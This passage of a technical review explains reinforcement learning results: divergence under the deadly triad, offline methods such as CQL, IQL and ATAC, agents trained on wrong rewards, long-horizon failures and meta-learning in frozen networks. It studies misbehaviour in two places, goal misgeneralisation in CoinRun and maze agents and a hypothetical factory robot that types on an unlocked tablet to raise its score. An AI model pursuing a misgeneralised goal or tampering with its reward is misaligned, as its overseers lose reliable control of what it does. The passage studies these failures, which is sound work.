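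Lu and colleagues' remedy is to store each value with the parameter settings that are compatible with the choices behind it. If a later choice leaves no compatible setting, the learner discards the value. They tested this on a 4 × 4 grid with four random features per action and a 5 × 5 grid with five, where each feature is a number that the learner multiplies by a parameter. Ordinary methods produced greedy policies with an expected return of zero in nine of ten trials on the smaller grid and in all ten on the larger. The new method came close to the optimum on both.

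These approximators are tiny, and it isn't clear how much the problem affects large networks. Lu and colleagues argue that a network of any fixed size has some combination of choices it can't represent, so more data and more capacity don't remove the problem in principle. But the combinations a large network can't represent may not matter for reward, and Lu and colleagues left open how common the problem is in practice. Storing all the compatible settings is impractical for large problems. *ConQUR* (2020) offers a way to reduce the bias in deep Q-learning.

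### Actions missing from the data

Suppose the market also sells soup, which would score 3, but no robot in the log has bought it. In a table, the entry for soup keeps its starting value. A network computes a value for soup from what it has learned about other meals, and that value might be 14. The maximum then selects soup, and the value of crossing the road rises to 12.6, more than any lunch can score. A robot that acts on its own estimates will buy the soup and correct the error, but one that learns only from the log can't.

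Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They also prove that Q-learning with a table, when it learns from a fixed log, converges to the optimal values of a different environment. In that environment, each action leads to its next states as often as it did in the log, and any action missing from the log ends the episode with a reward equal to its starting estimate. The learned values are therefore optimal for an environment made up partly of the learner's initial guesses. With a network, these guesses also change during training as the network fits other actions.

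Fujimoto and colleagues tested deep networks on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, in which a second network learns to pick the action that the value network rates highest. A new DDPG agent learned from three different sets of data without ever acting itself:

- *Final buffer.* Another DDPG agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and the new agent learned from everything it had experienced.
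- *Concurrent.* The two agents trained at the same time on identical data, but only one of them controlled the robot.
- *Imitation.* A fully trained agent supplied a million steps of expert behaviour.

In all three cases the new agent performed much worse than the agent that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. In the concurrent test, the gap in performance was large in every trial, even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. In the imitation test, the agent quickly learned to take actions the expert hadn't taken, because it had overestimated their values.

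These failures are surprising because engineers describe DQN and DDPG as off-policy. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that such agents normally learn from a buffer of their own recent behaviour, which resembles their current policy. Their success is therefore poor evidence that they can learn from behaviour very different from their own.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed the concurrent test into a general method. They trained pairs of Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games. The active agent played the game, and the passive agent learned from the same batches of data in the same order. Their networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. They trained each pair for 200 million steps of play and ran a separate test of both agents after every million.

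The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy policies differed in more than 75% of states on average. The agents tended to assign similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar values to other actions. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

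In a second design, the researchers trained an agent, copied it, and then stopped training the original while the copy learned from the original's continued play. The copy started with a good policy and received data from that same policy, but its performance still collapsed rapidly in all but the easiest games.

The experiments suggest that the maximum isn't the main cause of the passive agent's poor play. When the passive agent used targets computed entirely by the active agent's networks, it no longer overestimated values compared with the active agent, but it still played far worse in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues also trained copies using Sarsa and using regression on the observed returns. The regression involves neither bootstrapping nor a maximum, and it predicted the returns of the recorded behaviour well. But an agent that chose the actions with the highest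 predicted values played just as badly.

So this failure also affects learners that estimate Q^π from on-policy data. In the regression experiment, the agent takes a maximum only when it chooses an action, and by then the network's values for rarely tried actions are already wrong. Any learner can be misled by missing actions if it picks the action with the highest estimated value when the data support only one of the estimates.

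The performance gap between the passive and active agents narrowed when the active agent took more random actions, which broadened the data. Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive agent play and mixed its own experience into its training data. The gap shrank substantially when this experience made up 10–20% of the data, and disappeared when it made up half. Training more on the same data made the passive agent worse.

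The main problem with such data is therefore that they cover too narrow a range of behaviour, rather than that the behaviour is poor. A competent agent that rarely varies its actions leaves little evidence about the alternatives, and a clumsy agent may leave much more. One remedy is to keep the learned values close to the behaviour in the data. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) does this mainly to keep an agent out of unsafe states.

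### When the estimates grow without limit

Value estimates can grow without limit even when every action is in the data. Suppose there are two states and no rewards. From the first state the agent can only advance to the second. There it can advance or quit, and both end the episode. The learner uses a single parameter, w, to estimate the value of advancing, which it puts at w in the first state and 2w in the second. It stores the value of quitting separately as 0, which is correct. Setting w to 0 would make every value correct, but w starts at 1. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1.

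The target for the first step is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is higher than the estimate of w, so the update raises w by 8%. This also raises the estimate in the second state, and with it the next target. When the agent advances from the second state and receives nothing, the update cuts w by 40%. The result depends on how often each update happens:

- If the data come from a policy that advances from the second state one time in ten, there are ten increases of 8% for every cut of 40%. On average, w grows by about 30% every ten trips and passes 100 billion within a thousand trips.
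- If the agent follows its own greedy policy, it advances from the second state every time, because 2w is greater than 0. Each trip then includes one increase and one cut, and w shrinks by about 35% per trip.

The problem in this example comes from combining off-policy data, bootstrapping and approximation, which researchers call the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three solves it. Training on greedy data brings w down, as does training on complete returns, which are all 0. A table would store the two estimates separately, so raising one wouldn't raise the other. Sarsa would also bring w down on the first set of data, because the next action in its target is usually "quit".

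The best-known example of this kind is Leemon Baird's, from 1995. In its usual form it has seven states, no rewards and eight parameters, which can represent the correct values, which are all 0. The behaviour policy visits all the states equally often, while the target policy always goes to the seventh. The parameters grow without limit even though the target policy is fixed, so divergence doesn't require the maximum.

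Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give a condition under which Q-learning does converge if its estimates are linear, meaning that each one is a sum of features multiplied by parameters. The agent must follow a fixed policy that tries every action, and the step sizes must shrink as in the tabular theorem. For some positive η and every setting θ of the parameters, the following must also hold:

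Σ_π ≥ 2(1 + η)γ² Σ*_π(θ)

With one feature, Σ_π is the average square of that feature for the actions the agent takes, and Σ*_π(θ) is the same average for the greedy actions in the same states. With several features, both are matrices. In the two-state example, the feature for w is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. Its average square is 0.7 under the policy that advances one time in ten, and 2.5 for the greedy actions when w is positive. The condition fails because it would require 0.7 to be more than 1.62 times 2.5, which is 4.05.

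Melo and colleagues say that their condition will seldom hold in practice. If the features have the same overall size for every action, the condition requires γ to be below about 0.71. It is only a sufficient condition, so Q-learning can still converge without it. More generally, they conclude that when distant rewards matter a lot, an agent's data can safely be used to learn only about greedy policies close to the policy that produced the data. When Q-learning does converge, it reaches a set of values that, among those the features can express, best fit the targets computed from those same values. These values generally differ from Q*.

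More recent work also suggests that agents should act on their own estimates during training. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) analyses linear Q-learning with one parameter and two actions. The average update is stable in only one of the three cases the paper identifies if the training policy ignores the current estimates, for example by choosing actions at random, but in all three if the policy favours actions with high estimates. Such a policy tries the actions the learner may be overestimating, as the passive Atari agents did when allowed to play.

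Engineers use target networks and replay buffers to limit these problems. Liu notes that these methods remove the most immediate instabilities but don't make deep Q-learning safe in general.

### Reading a network's values

Some value estimates are higher than any policy could achieve. The original DQN clipped every reward to −1, 0 or +1. With γ = 0.99, no policy can then earn a discounted return above 100, so any higher estimate is wrong. Clipping also makes an action that scores 10 points count the same as one that scores 1,000, so the optimal policy for the clipped rewards may not be the one with the highest score in the game.

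Q-learning with a network still estimates optimal values, but it is no longer guaranteed to reach them when the agent itself behaves poorly. In the experiments above, the values became more reliable when the agent tried the actions it rated highly, or when data collected by others included many alternative actions. An agent that collects its own data by trying the actions it rates highly is closer to an on-policy learner than the term "off-policy" suggests.

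This also makes it harder to infer what an agent pursues from the values it has learned. Suppose a robot trains on the factory log and then drives up to the unlocked tablet in the corridor. Its network may have generalised correctly from the recorded collisions, which did raise the score. Or it may have overestimated the value of an action that appears nowhere in the log. The robot would behave the same way in either case until it received the score.

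## Experiments on learning from fixed records of suboptimal behaviour

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner has to produce a policy from a fixed set of recorded steps, without collecting any more. This is a strict test of whether an agent can learn optimal behaviour from poor behaviour. A robot that learns only from the factory log, for example, can't check whether the tablet, or the soup nobody has bought, is as valuable as its network estimates. To limit the damage from overestimates, most offline methods include some form of *pessimism*, which makes the learner assume the worst, or at least not the best, about whatever is missing from the data.

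### Two ways to stay close to the data

Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced *conservative Q-learning* (CQL) in 2020. It adds a penalty to the usual error:

loss = ½ × (average squared temporal-difference error) + λ × [average of log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions]

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term in the square brackets is a soft maximum of the values of all possible actions, recorded or not. Reducing it lowers the highest values, while the second term pushes the values of the recorded actions back up.

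Suppose the network values noodles at 10, the sandwich at 2 and the soup at 14. For each unit of λ, the penalty pushes the soup's value down with a force of 0.98 and pushes the values of noodles and the sandwich up with forces of 0.08 and 0.90. The recorded scores pull the values of noodles and the sandwich back towards 10 and 2. No recorded score pulls the soup's value back up, so it keeps falling until it no longer affects the maximum.

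The penalty also distorts the values of recorded actions, because it favours common ones. The factory robot buys noodles only one time in ten. If the learner keeps a table and λ is 0.5, the loss is lowest with noodles at about 5.7 and the sandwich at about 2.5, so the learner still prefers noodles. Once λ exceeds 1.8, the sandwich has the higher value and the learner copies the factory robot's bad habit. The designer has to choose λ without trying out the resulting policy, because the log is fixed.

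*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced in 2021, avoids the soup by never asking for its value during value learning. It learns a value V for each state alongside the usual action values:

loss for V = average of |κ − 1[u < 0]| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

loss for Q = average of (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

Both averages cover only recorded actions. The term 1[u < 0] equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With κ at 0.5, errors in both directions count equally, so V converges to the average value of the recorded actions. With κ at 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high, which moves V towards the value of the best recorded action. Statisticians call the result an expectile. The results for the factory robot's log are as follows.

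| κ | Value of being at the market | Value of crossing the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.52 |
| 0.7 | 3.65 | 3.28 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 9.33 | 8.4 |

The top row gives the factory policy's own value. The value of crossing approaches the optimal 9 as κ approaches 1. The canteen is worth 5, so a greedy robot crosses the road when κ is 0.9 but not when it is 0.7. IQL thus covers the range between Sarsa and a Q-learner that considers only recorded actions.

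IQL needs the separate loss for Q because next states can depend on chance. If the learner applied the expectile directly to the observed targets, it would overvalue actions that happened to turn out well. Training Q with the ordinary squared error averages over the possible next states before IQL applies the expectile. To act, IQL trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values.

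### Offline learning against imitation

The obvious alternative is imitation, or behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with several offline methods on D4RL, a widely used collection of datasets from simulated robots. They mainly studied wrong rewards, but they also trained every method on the true ones. On the D4RL scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

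| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Half-cheetah, random | −0.1 | 1.9 | 30.7 | 18.6 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 85.0 | 57.4 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 79.7 | 61.0 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 74.1 | 57.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 88.8 | 109.2 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 101.2 | 110.3 |

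A partly trained agent produced the "medium" data. "Medium-replay" contains the data an agent collected while training to that level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data.

On the medium-replay data, both methods did much better than the average recorded behaviour, and better than imitation. On expert data they brought no improvement, and CQL did slightly worse. With random data, neither came close to an expert. CQL scored 30.7 on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner whose episodes don't end if it falls, but only 3.0 on the one-legged hopper.

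A learner can score above the average of its data without joining parts of different episodes. Judging by the average score in the medium-expert hopper data, about a third of the episodes come from the expert, and a learner could score about 108 just by copying those. The offline methods in this comparison also had some help from outside the data, because Li and colleagues ran up to four settings in the simulator for each dataset and kept the best-scoring one.

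Kumar, Hong and colleagues examined when rewards are worth using in *Should I Run Offline Reinforcement Learning or Behavioral Cloning?* (2022). They distinguished states where many actions are acceptable from a smaller number where the choice is critical. A robot can take almost any path across an open floor but has to steer precisely through a narrow door. An imitator tries to copy the recorded action equally well in both places, while a learner that uses rewards can learn which choices matter.

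"When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?" (Kumar et al., 2022) concludes that offline reinforcement learning can beat imitation even when both learn from expert data, particularly when rewards are sparse. It also shows that offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy data can outperform imitation of an expert, especially on long tasks. Experiments in mazes, robot manipulation and Atari games supported this. Noise helps because it gives the learner evidence about alternative actions, as it did for the passive Atari agents.

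Imitation still works better in some settings. Li and colleagues also tested 15 Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm does things such as opening doors and pushing objects. For each task, they recorded 10 episodes from a competent script and 100 from the same script with random noise added to its actions. They then tested the agents on goals that were not in the data. Imitation generally did well and often did better than offline methods that were given the true rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that overfitting, or errors from calculating values over long tasks, could explain some of the cases in which the offline methods did worse.

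### One improvement or many

A learner might beat imitation without a maximising target, by estimating the values of the recorded behaviour, as Sarsa does, and then choosing better actions once. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues tested this in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021). Their method learns Q^π for the behaviour policy, then improves the policy once while keeping it close to the data, and never evaluates the improved policy.

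On a large part of D4RL, this one-step method beat the published results of methods that improve the policy repeatedly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that those methods did worse because estimates of a new policy's value from old data are imprecise, and each further improvement exploits the errors.

After one improvement on the factory policy, the lunch robot goes to the canteen. It would now buy noodles if it reached the market, but its value for crossing, 2.52, is still based on usually buying the sandwich there. A second round of evaluation would raise that value to 9. One improvement is enough when each choice looks good however well the agent behaves later, but more rounds help when a choice is good only if later choices also improve.

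Kostrikov and colleagues compared the methods on both kinds of task. The averages below cover nine D4RL datasets for running and hopping robots, and two datasets from a large maze. In the maze, a simulated four-legged robot gets a reward only at the goal. The designers recorded trips between many places so that a learner would have to combine the trips.

| Method | Running and hopping | Large maze |
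|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 | 0 |
| One-step improvement | 76 | 0 |
| CQL | 78 | 15 |
| IQL | 77 | 44 |

The first improvement provides almost all of the gain over imitation on the running tasks, but no gain in the large maze. Kostrikov and colleagues also varied κ while leaving the rest of IQL unchanged, and found that a high κ was crucial in the mazes. This result is better evidence for the approximate maximum than the table, because the methods in the table differ in several other ways. It also supports the earlier argument about joining episodes at the junction.

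### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues found that an offline agent can perform well without having learned which actions lead to reward. They replaced the rewards in the data with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained agents on the altered data and scored their behaviour using the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents across the whole project.

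Some of the strongest results came from ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic), an offline method with a provable form of pessimism.

| Dataset and method | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium: ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium: IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay: ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium: ATAC | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
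| Walker, medium: CQL | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

On the medium hopper data, ATAC scored higher with each kind of wrong reward than with the true one, and far higher than imitation, which scored 53.3. In theory, an agent trained with the negated rewards should have learned to fall over or hop backwards.

Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with a bias in the data. A hopper episode stops when the robot falls, so the log contains nothing about what happens next. A pessimistic learner gives a low value to anything that leads outside the data, including actions that cause a fall several steps later. It therefore learns to keep the robot upright. Longer episodes also tend to have higher scores in this dataset, so a policy that avoids falling is usually good.

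Suppose every recorded reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and the learner assigns a value of −100 to leaving the data. An action that makes a fall unavoidable three steps later is worth −100 × 0.9³ = −72.9, while staying upright indefinitely is worth 0. If every reward is instead −1, staying upright is worth −10 and the action that leads to a fall is worth about −75.6, so the robot still stays upright. But if the learner had valued leaving the data at only −5, that action would be worth about −6.4, and the robot would choose to fall. Pessimism therefore has to be strong enough to outweigh whatever the wrong rewards encourage.

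Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem:

maximise the expected return under the recorded rewards, subject to V_c^π ≤ 0

Here c is 1 for any state-action pair outside the data and 0 otherwise, so the constraint rules out policies that ever leave the data. If every policy that satisfies it also performs well under the true reward, the recorded rewards hardly matter. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay inside the data a survival instinct, although it comes from ordinary value calculations and doesn't require the agent to care about survival.

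This also explains where the effect fails. Half-cheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so agents can't learn from avoiding an early end, and those with wrong rewards mostly did about as well as imitation. The medium-replay data come from many different policies, so there are more ways to stay inside the data, and some of them are bad. With expert data, an agent must act like the expert to stay inside the data. CQL scored 108 on the expert walker data with each of the wrong rewards, the same as with the true one.

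### How much the wrong-reward results show

The results are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues used the true rewards to choose settings, even though the agents never saw those rewards. For each dataset and each type of wrong reward, the researchers tested different amounts of pessimism and kept the one with the highest true score, which someone without the true rewards couldn't do.

They also deleted the final step of each fall from the hopper and walker data before training on wrong rewards. Otherwise, falling would have been part of the data, and a pessimistic learner would have had no reason to avoid it. But even with the true rewards, the deletion lowered CQL's score on the medium walker data from 81.4 to 2.1, so its score of 2.0 with zero rewards shows almost nothing about the effect of the rewards. ATAC's results are easier to interpret because the deletion only lowered its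 score from 86.8 to 86.4.

Deleting the falls partly explains another surprising result. On data from a hopper that moved at random, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true rewards but 30.5 with the negated ones. It scored 18.8 with the true rewards when the falls were deleted. Negating the rewards therefore appears to have raised the score, but by less than the difference between 5.6 and 30.5.

A good score from an offline agent is weak evidence that it has learned the value of reward. Li and colleagues recommend training agents on wrong rewards as a baseline, so that researchers can subtract the performance that comes from the data and pessimism alone. The experiments also show that an agent can perform well without pursuing reward. An agent that hops forward after training on negated rewards isn't doing so because hopping forward was rewarded in its training data.

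### Does pessimism prevent new behaviour?

A learner this attached to its data can't discover individual actions that the data don't contain. The pessimistic lunch robot will never buy the soup, even if soup is the best meal at the market. However, the learner can still combine recorded actions in new ways. The random hopper stayed upright for an average of only 22 steps, but the ATAC agent trained on its data with negated rewards lasted 959. The agent learned to balance from episodes that mostly ended in a quick fall, although its score of 30.5 suggests that it didn't travel very far.

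The restriction also makes some faults hard to correct. Li and colleagues warn that if the data reflect a social bias, relabelling the same data with different rewards may not remove the bias. If the data favour behaviour the user doesn't want, even the correct rewards may not lead to the right behaviour. More varied data would give the correct rewards more influence, but also make the agent more sensitive to incorrect ones.

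In the example of the tablet in the corridor, pessimism might not protect the worker if the log contains the accidental collisions. One method Li and colleagues use in a small grid subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action that appears n times in the data. Suppose the penalty is 20/√n. A single recorded collision with a score of 100 would still be valued at 80, well above the score for any lunch. If the engineers delete the collisions, however, typing on the tablet becomes an unrecorded action, and a pessimistic robot will avoid it.

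Li and colleagues tested this kind of deletion on 16 simulated safety tasks. They removed every step that had a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks. The best specialised safety method for each task, which could use the unsafe steps and was given the limit, did so on 7. But on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit. Li and colleagues think safe policies are hard to learn from those datasets, since the other methods struggled too. Removing unsafe steps therefore helps, but doesn't guarantee that a learner will keep to the safe behaviour in the data.

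### Why long tasks remain difficult

More data should help an offline learner, as long as the data cover the right actions. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* on four difficult tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. In one task, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, it solves a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing one button changes others. In the fourth, a simulated humanoid walks through a giant maze.

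The data came from scripts that moved random cubes, pressed random buttons or walked to random places, without knowing the test goals. To reach those goals, the agents had to combine pieces of this aimless behaviour. To rule out simpler problems, Park and colleagues gave the agents exact descriptions of the state instead of images and removed goals that might require behaviour unlike that in the data.

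None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps. The table gives final success rates in per cent on three of the tasks.

| Method | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IQL | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| SAC+BC, one-step targets | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| SAC+BC, multi-step targets | 71 | 36 | 0 |
| Imitation with subgoals | 5 | 4 | 27 |
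| SHARSA | 96 | 71 | 21 |

SAC+BC trains a policy to choose actions with high estimated values and penalises it for moving away from the recorded actions. Park and colleagues tried networks of up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the normal size, along with longer training, transformers and several other changes. Some helped on particular tasks, but none improved results on every task. The standard methods did generally improve with more data on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the scripts covered enough behaviour.

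Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks, because bootstrapping accumulates errors over more steps in longer tasks. They tested this in a simple combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a line. In each state, the correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal.

The experiment compared ordinary one-step DQN with a version whose targets add up 64 rewards before using a value estimate. The data covered both actions in every state, so missing actions couldn't explain a failure. As the lock got longer, one-step DQN's performance dropped faster. The two versions had similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step values were much further from Q*, especially at states far from the goal. Each value can therefore closely match its target even when the values as a whole are badly wrong.

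This lock is demanding because the correct action is only slightly better than a wrong one. In the longest version, the value of the first state is about −4,095, but a wrong action there wastes only one step, so the correct action is better by just 1. If each one-step update introduced an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the errors could add up to about 41 by the first state. With 64-step targets and the same error per update, they would add up to about 0.64. Errors could easily hide a difference of 1 unless they affected both actions equally.

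However, the 64-step learner had more helpful data, which Park and colleagues built from runs of 64 correct or 64 incorrect actions. An agent choosing at random would produce a correct run about once in 18 quintillion attempts. The experiment therefore shows that fewer updates reduce the accumulation of errors, but it does not show that multi-step targets can recover optimal behaviour from random data. If runs mixed correct and incorrect actions, those targets would include the recorded mistakes, as the two-step target at the junction did.

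### Subgoals and the return of Sarsa

SHARSA, the most successful method in the button puzzles, learns values with a form of Sarsa rather than with a maximising target. It also learns from the data which states the scripts tend to reach 25 steps later, or 50 in the other tasks. It proposes 32 such states as subgoals, picks the one with the highest learned value, and imitates recorded actions that lead there. It therefore makes a single improvement to the recorded behaviour, in the choice of a subgoal many steps ahead.

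Park and colleagues also replaced the Sarsa values in SHARSA with IQL values, using a κ of 0.7 or 0.9, but Sarsa was enough to achieve the best results. A high κ was crucial in the earlier maze experiments, but the methods work over different distances, and the scripts in the later experiments reached a great variety of goals. If a slow, aimless script still tends to reach the goal sooner from good subgoals than from bad ones, its own values rank the subgoals correctly. The lunch robot behaved so badly at the market that its values ranked the better route below the worse one.

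The results also suggest that errors in the values are only part of the problem. Multi-step targets helped a lot with the buttons and in the humanoid maze, where success after a million training steps rose from 5% to 82%, but they did not help with the eight cubes. On that task, even imitation succeeded 27% of the time once it had subgoals, slightly more than SHARSA. Park and colleagues argue that a policy can be hard to learn even from perfect values, because the right action depends on a distant goal in a complicated way that subgoals simplify.

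In a blog post based on this work, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park argues that current Q-learning methods don't readily extend to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. He points out that AlphaZero and the reinforcement learning used on language models don't depend on one-step temporal-difference learning. Those successes give his argument some support, but they also came in settings where new experience is easy to collect. Park also notes that off-policy learning has taught a real robot dog to walk in 20 minutes, which would be hard to do with a method that discards its old data.

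Park also expects policy gradients to accumulate less error, because they can estimate values over many steps of their own fresh experience, though these estimates are noisier. If he is right, off-policy learning is most useful in practice when data are hard to collect and tasks are short. In theory, it can learn what optimal behaviour would earn without observing it, but this becomes harder to achieve as the number of choices to correct increases.

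*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the task can also make the optimal policy impossible to identify, and distinguishes three ways this can happen. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-step methods assume the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. A learner that treats 50 recorded steps as a single choice can pick the best stretch available, but its values still reflect any mistakes within that stretch. Park and colleagues partly address this with a second version of SHARSA that also chooses among individual actions. This version reached 98% on the 20-button puzzle, but only 16% with the eight cubes.

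*RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025) proposes replacing temporal-difference learning with divide and conquer, and reports that the resulting algorithm scales well to long tasks. The idea is to estimate the value of a long route by combining the values of its shorter parts. Repeatedly halving a route of 1,024 steps takes 10 levels, whereas one-step learning has to pass value back through all 1,024 steps. The learner would still join parts of different episodes, but errors would have far fewer chances to accumulate.

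## What trained networks and animal brains have been found to represent

The simulated robots trained on negated rewards still hopped forward, for reasons that had little to do with those rewards. Nobody could have discovered this just by watching them. To find out what an agent's values depend on, researchers can change the environment and read the values again. They can also examine the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output.

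Researchers often read a network's activations with a *probe*, a simple function trained to predict some fact about the environment from those activations. If the probe succeeds, the network probably holds the information in an accessible form, though it may not use it. A probe can also succeed when the network represents only something correlated with that fact. In the training levels of the corridor game, a probe could predict the distance to the coin perfectly from a network that tracked only the distance to the right-hand end. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) therefore calls interventions an important check. In an intervention, researchers alter the representation and see whether the network's output changes.

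### Agents that ran past the coin

The corridor is a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun and three mazes using PPO, a policy-gradient method, and then changed one feature of each game.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
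|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Cheese maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Shape maze | Yellow line | Yellow gem and red line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests |

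The agents kept their skills but used them to reach the wrong place, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. In the keys game, only opening a chest earned reward. In training, there were always enough chests for the keys, so keys were worth collecting. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them.

More varied training reduced the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the CoinRun result and reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. The cheese maze needed more variety, as the agent still favoured the corner until the cheese appeared at random within quite a large region around it.

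Langosco and colleagues also used a test to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares whether a route is better explained by an agent maximising some reward or by an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small grid, a route to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. For a memorised route that failed when the starting point moved, the probability was about 7%. The test gives a useful definition of goal-directed behaviour, but a network can pass it without representing any reward function.

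To see what the agent valued, the researchers examined the critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates the value of each state under the current policy. Across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The coin slightly affected behaviour, however, as even agents that had only ever found it at the end collected it somewhat more often than they would have if it had been invisible.

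The critic and the actor, which chooses the moves, had also learned different things. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor went through it all 114 times it got that far. The critic's values were therefore not a reliable guide to what the agent would do next. Because these tests changed the game rather than the activations, they show what the critic's output followed but don't identify the internal features that produced it.

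A greedy Q-learner has no separate actor, so its highest estimate always predicts its next move. It might still go through the wall, because in training the best move beside the wall was one more step to the right, onto the coin. Once through, it would turn back only if "left" had the highest estimate. An agent that acts greedily on Sarsa values is just as predictable, so this predictability comes from choosing actions by their stored values, not from the maximum in Q-learning's target.

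### A learning procedure inside a frozen network

Gwern's example of a network that keeps adapting after its weights are frozen resembles a series of experiments at DeepMind. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next, using A2C, an on-policy actor–critic method. Each episode presented a new task from the same family, and the networks received their last action and reward as inputs. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the networks on further tasks.

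In the simplest family of tasks, the network chose between two levers, each with its own unknown chance of giving a reward of 1. After training on 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, and with its weights frozen, the network lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal method for this problem. These results average the best five of 100 training runs with different settings, so they don't show how well a typical run performs.

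Another family had eleven levers and allowed only five pulls. One lever gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1. The exact amount from the eleventh identified the lever that gave 5. Before any pulls, the expected reward was 0.55 from the eleventh lever and 1.4 from each of the others. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever first, then used its other four pulls on the lever that gave 5, for an average total of 20.55. So it had learned to give up immediate reward for information that would bring more reward later.

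The *two-step task* comes from neuroscience. From a first state, action A leads to state X 75% of the time and to state Y otherwise, while action B leads to Y 75% of the time and to X otherwise. In each episode, one of X and Y gives a reward of 1 on 90% of visits, and the other does so on 10%. If X is the better state, A yields an average reward of 0.7 and B yields 0.3.

Suppose the agent chooses B, happens to land in X and gets a reward. A learner that repeats rewarded actions will choose B again, but one that takes the odds into account will switch to A, which leads to X more often. Neuroscientists usually interpret this switching as evidence of *model-based* control, in which an agent uses a model of the environment to look ahead. The frozen network showed the same pattern, although A2C has no model of the environment.

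The network may not have been looking ahead, however. The odds of reaching X and Y did not change between episodes, so it could have learned the rule "choose A after a reward in X or a failure in Y", which gives the same choices as looking ahead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations are possible. In both the lever and two-step tasks, removing the reward input reduced performance to chance. This shows that the network used reward to adapt, but it doesn't show what the network computed from the reward.

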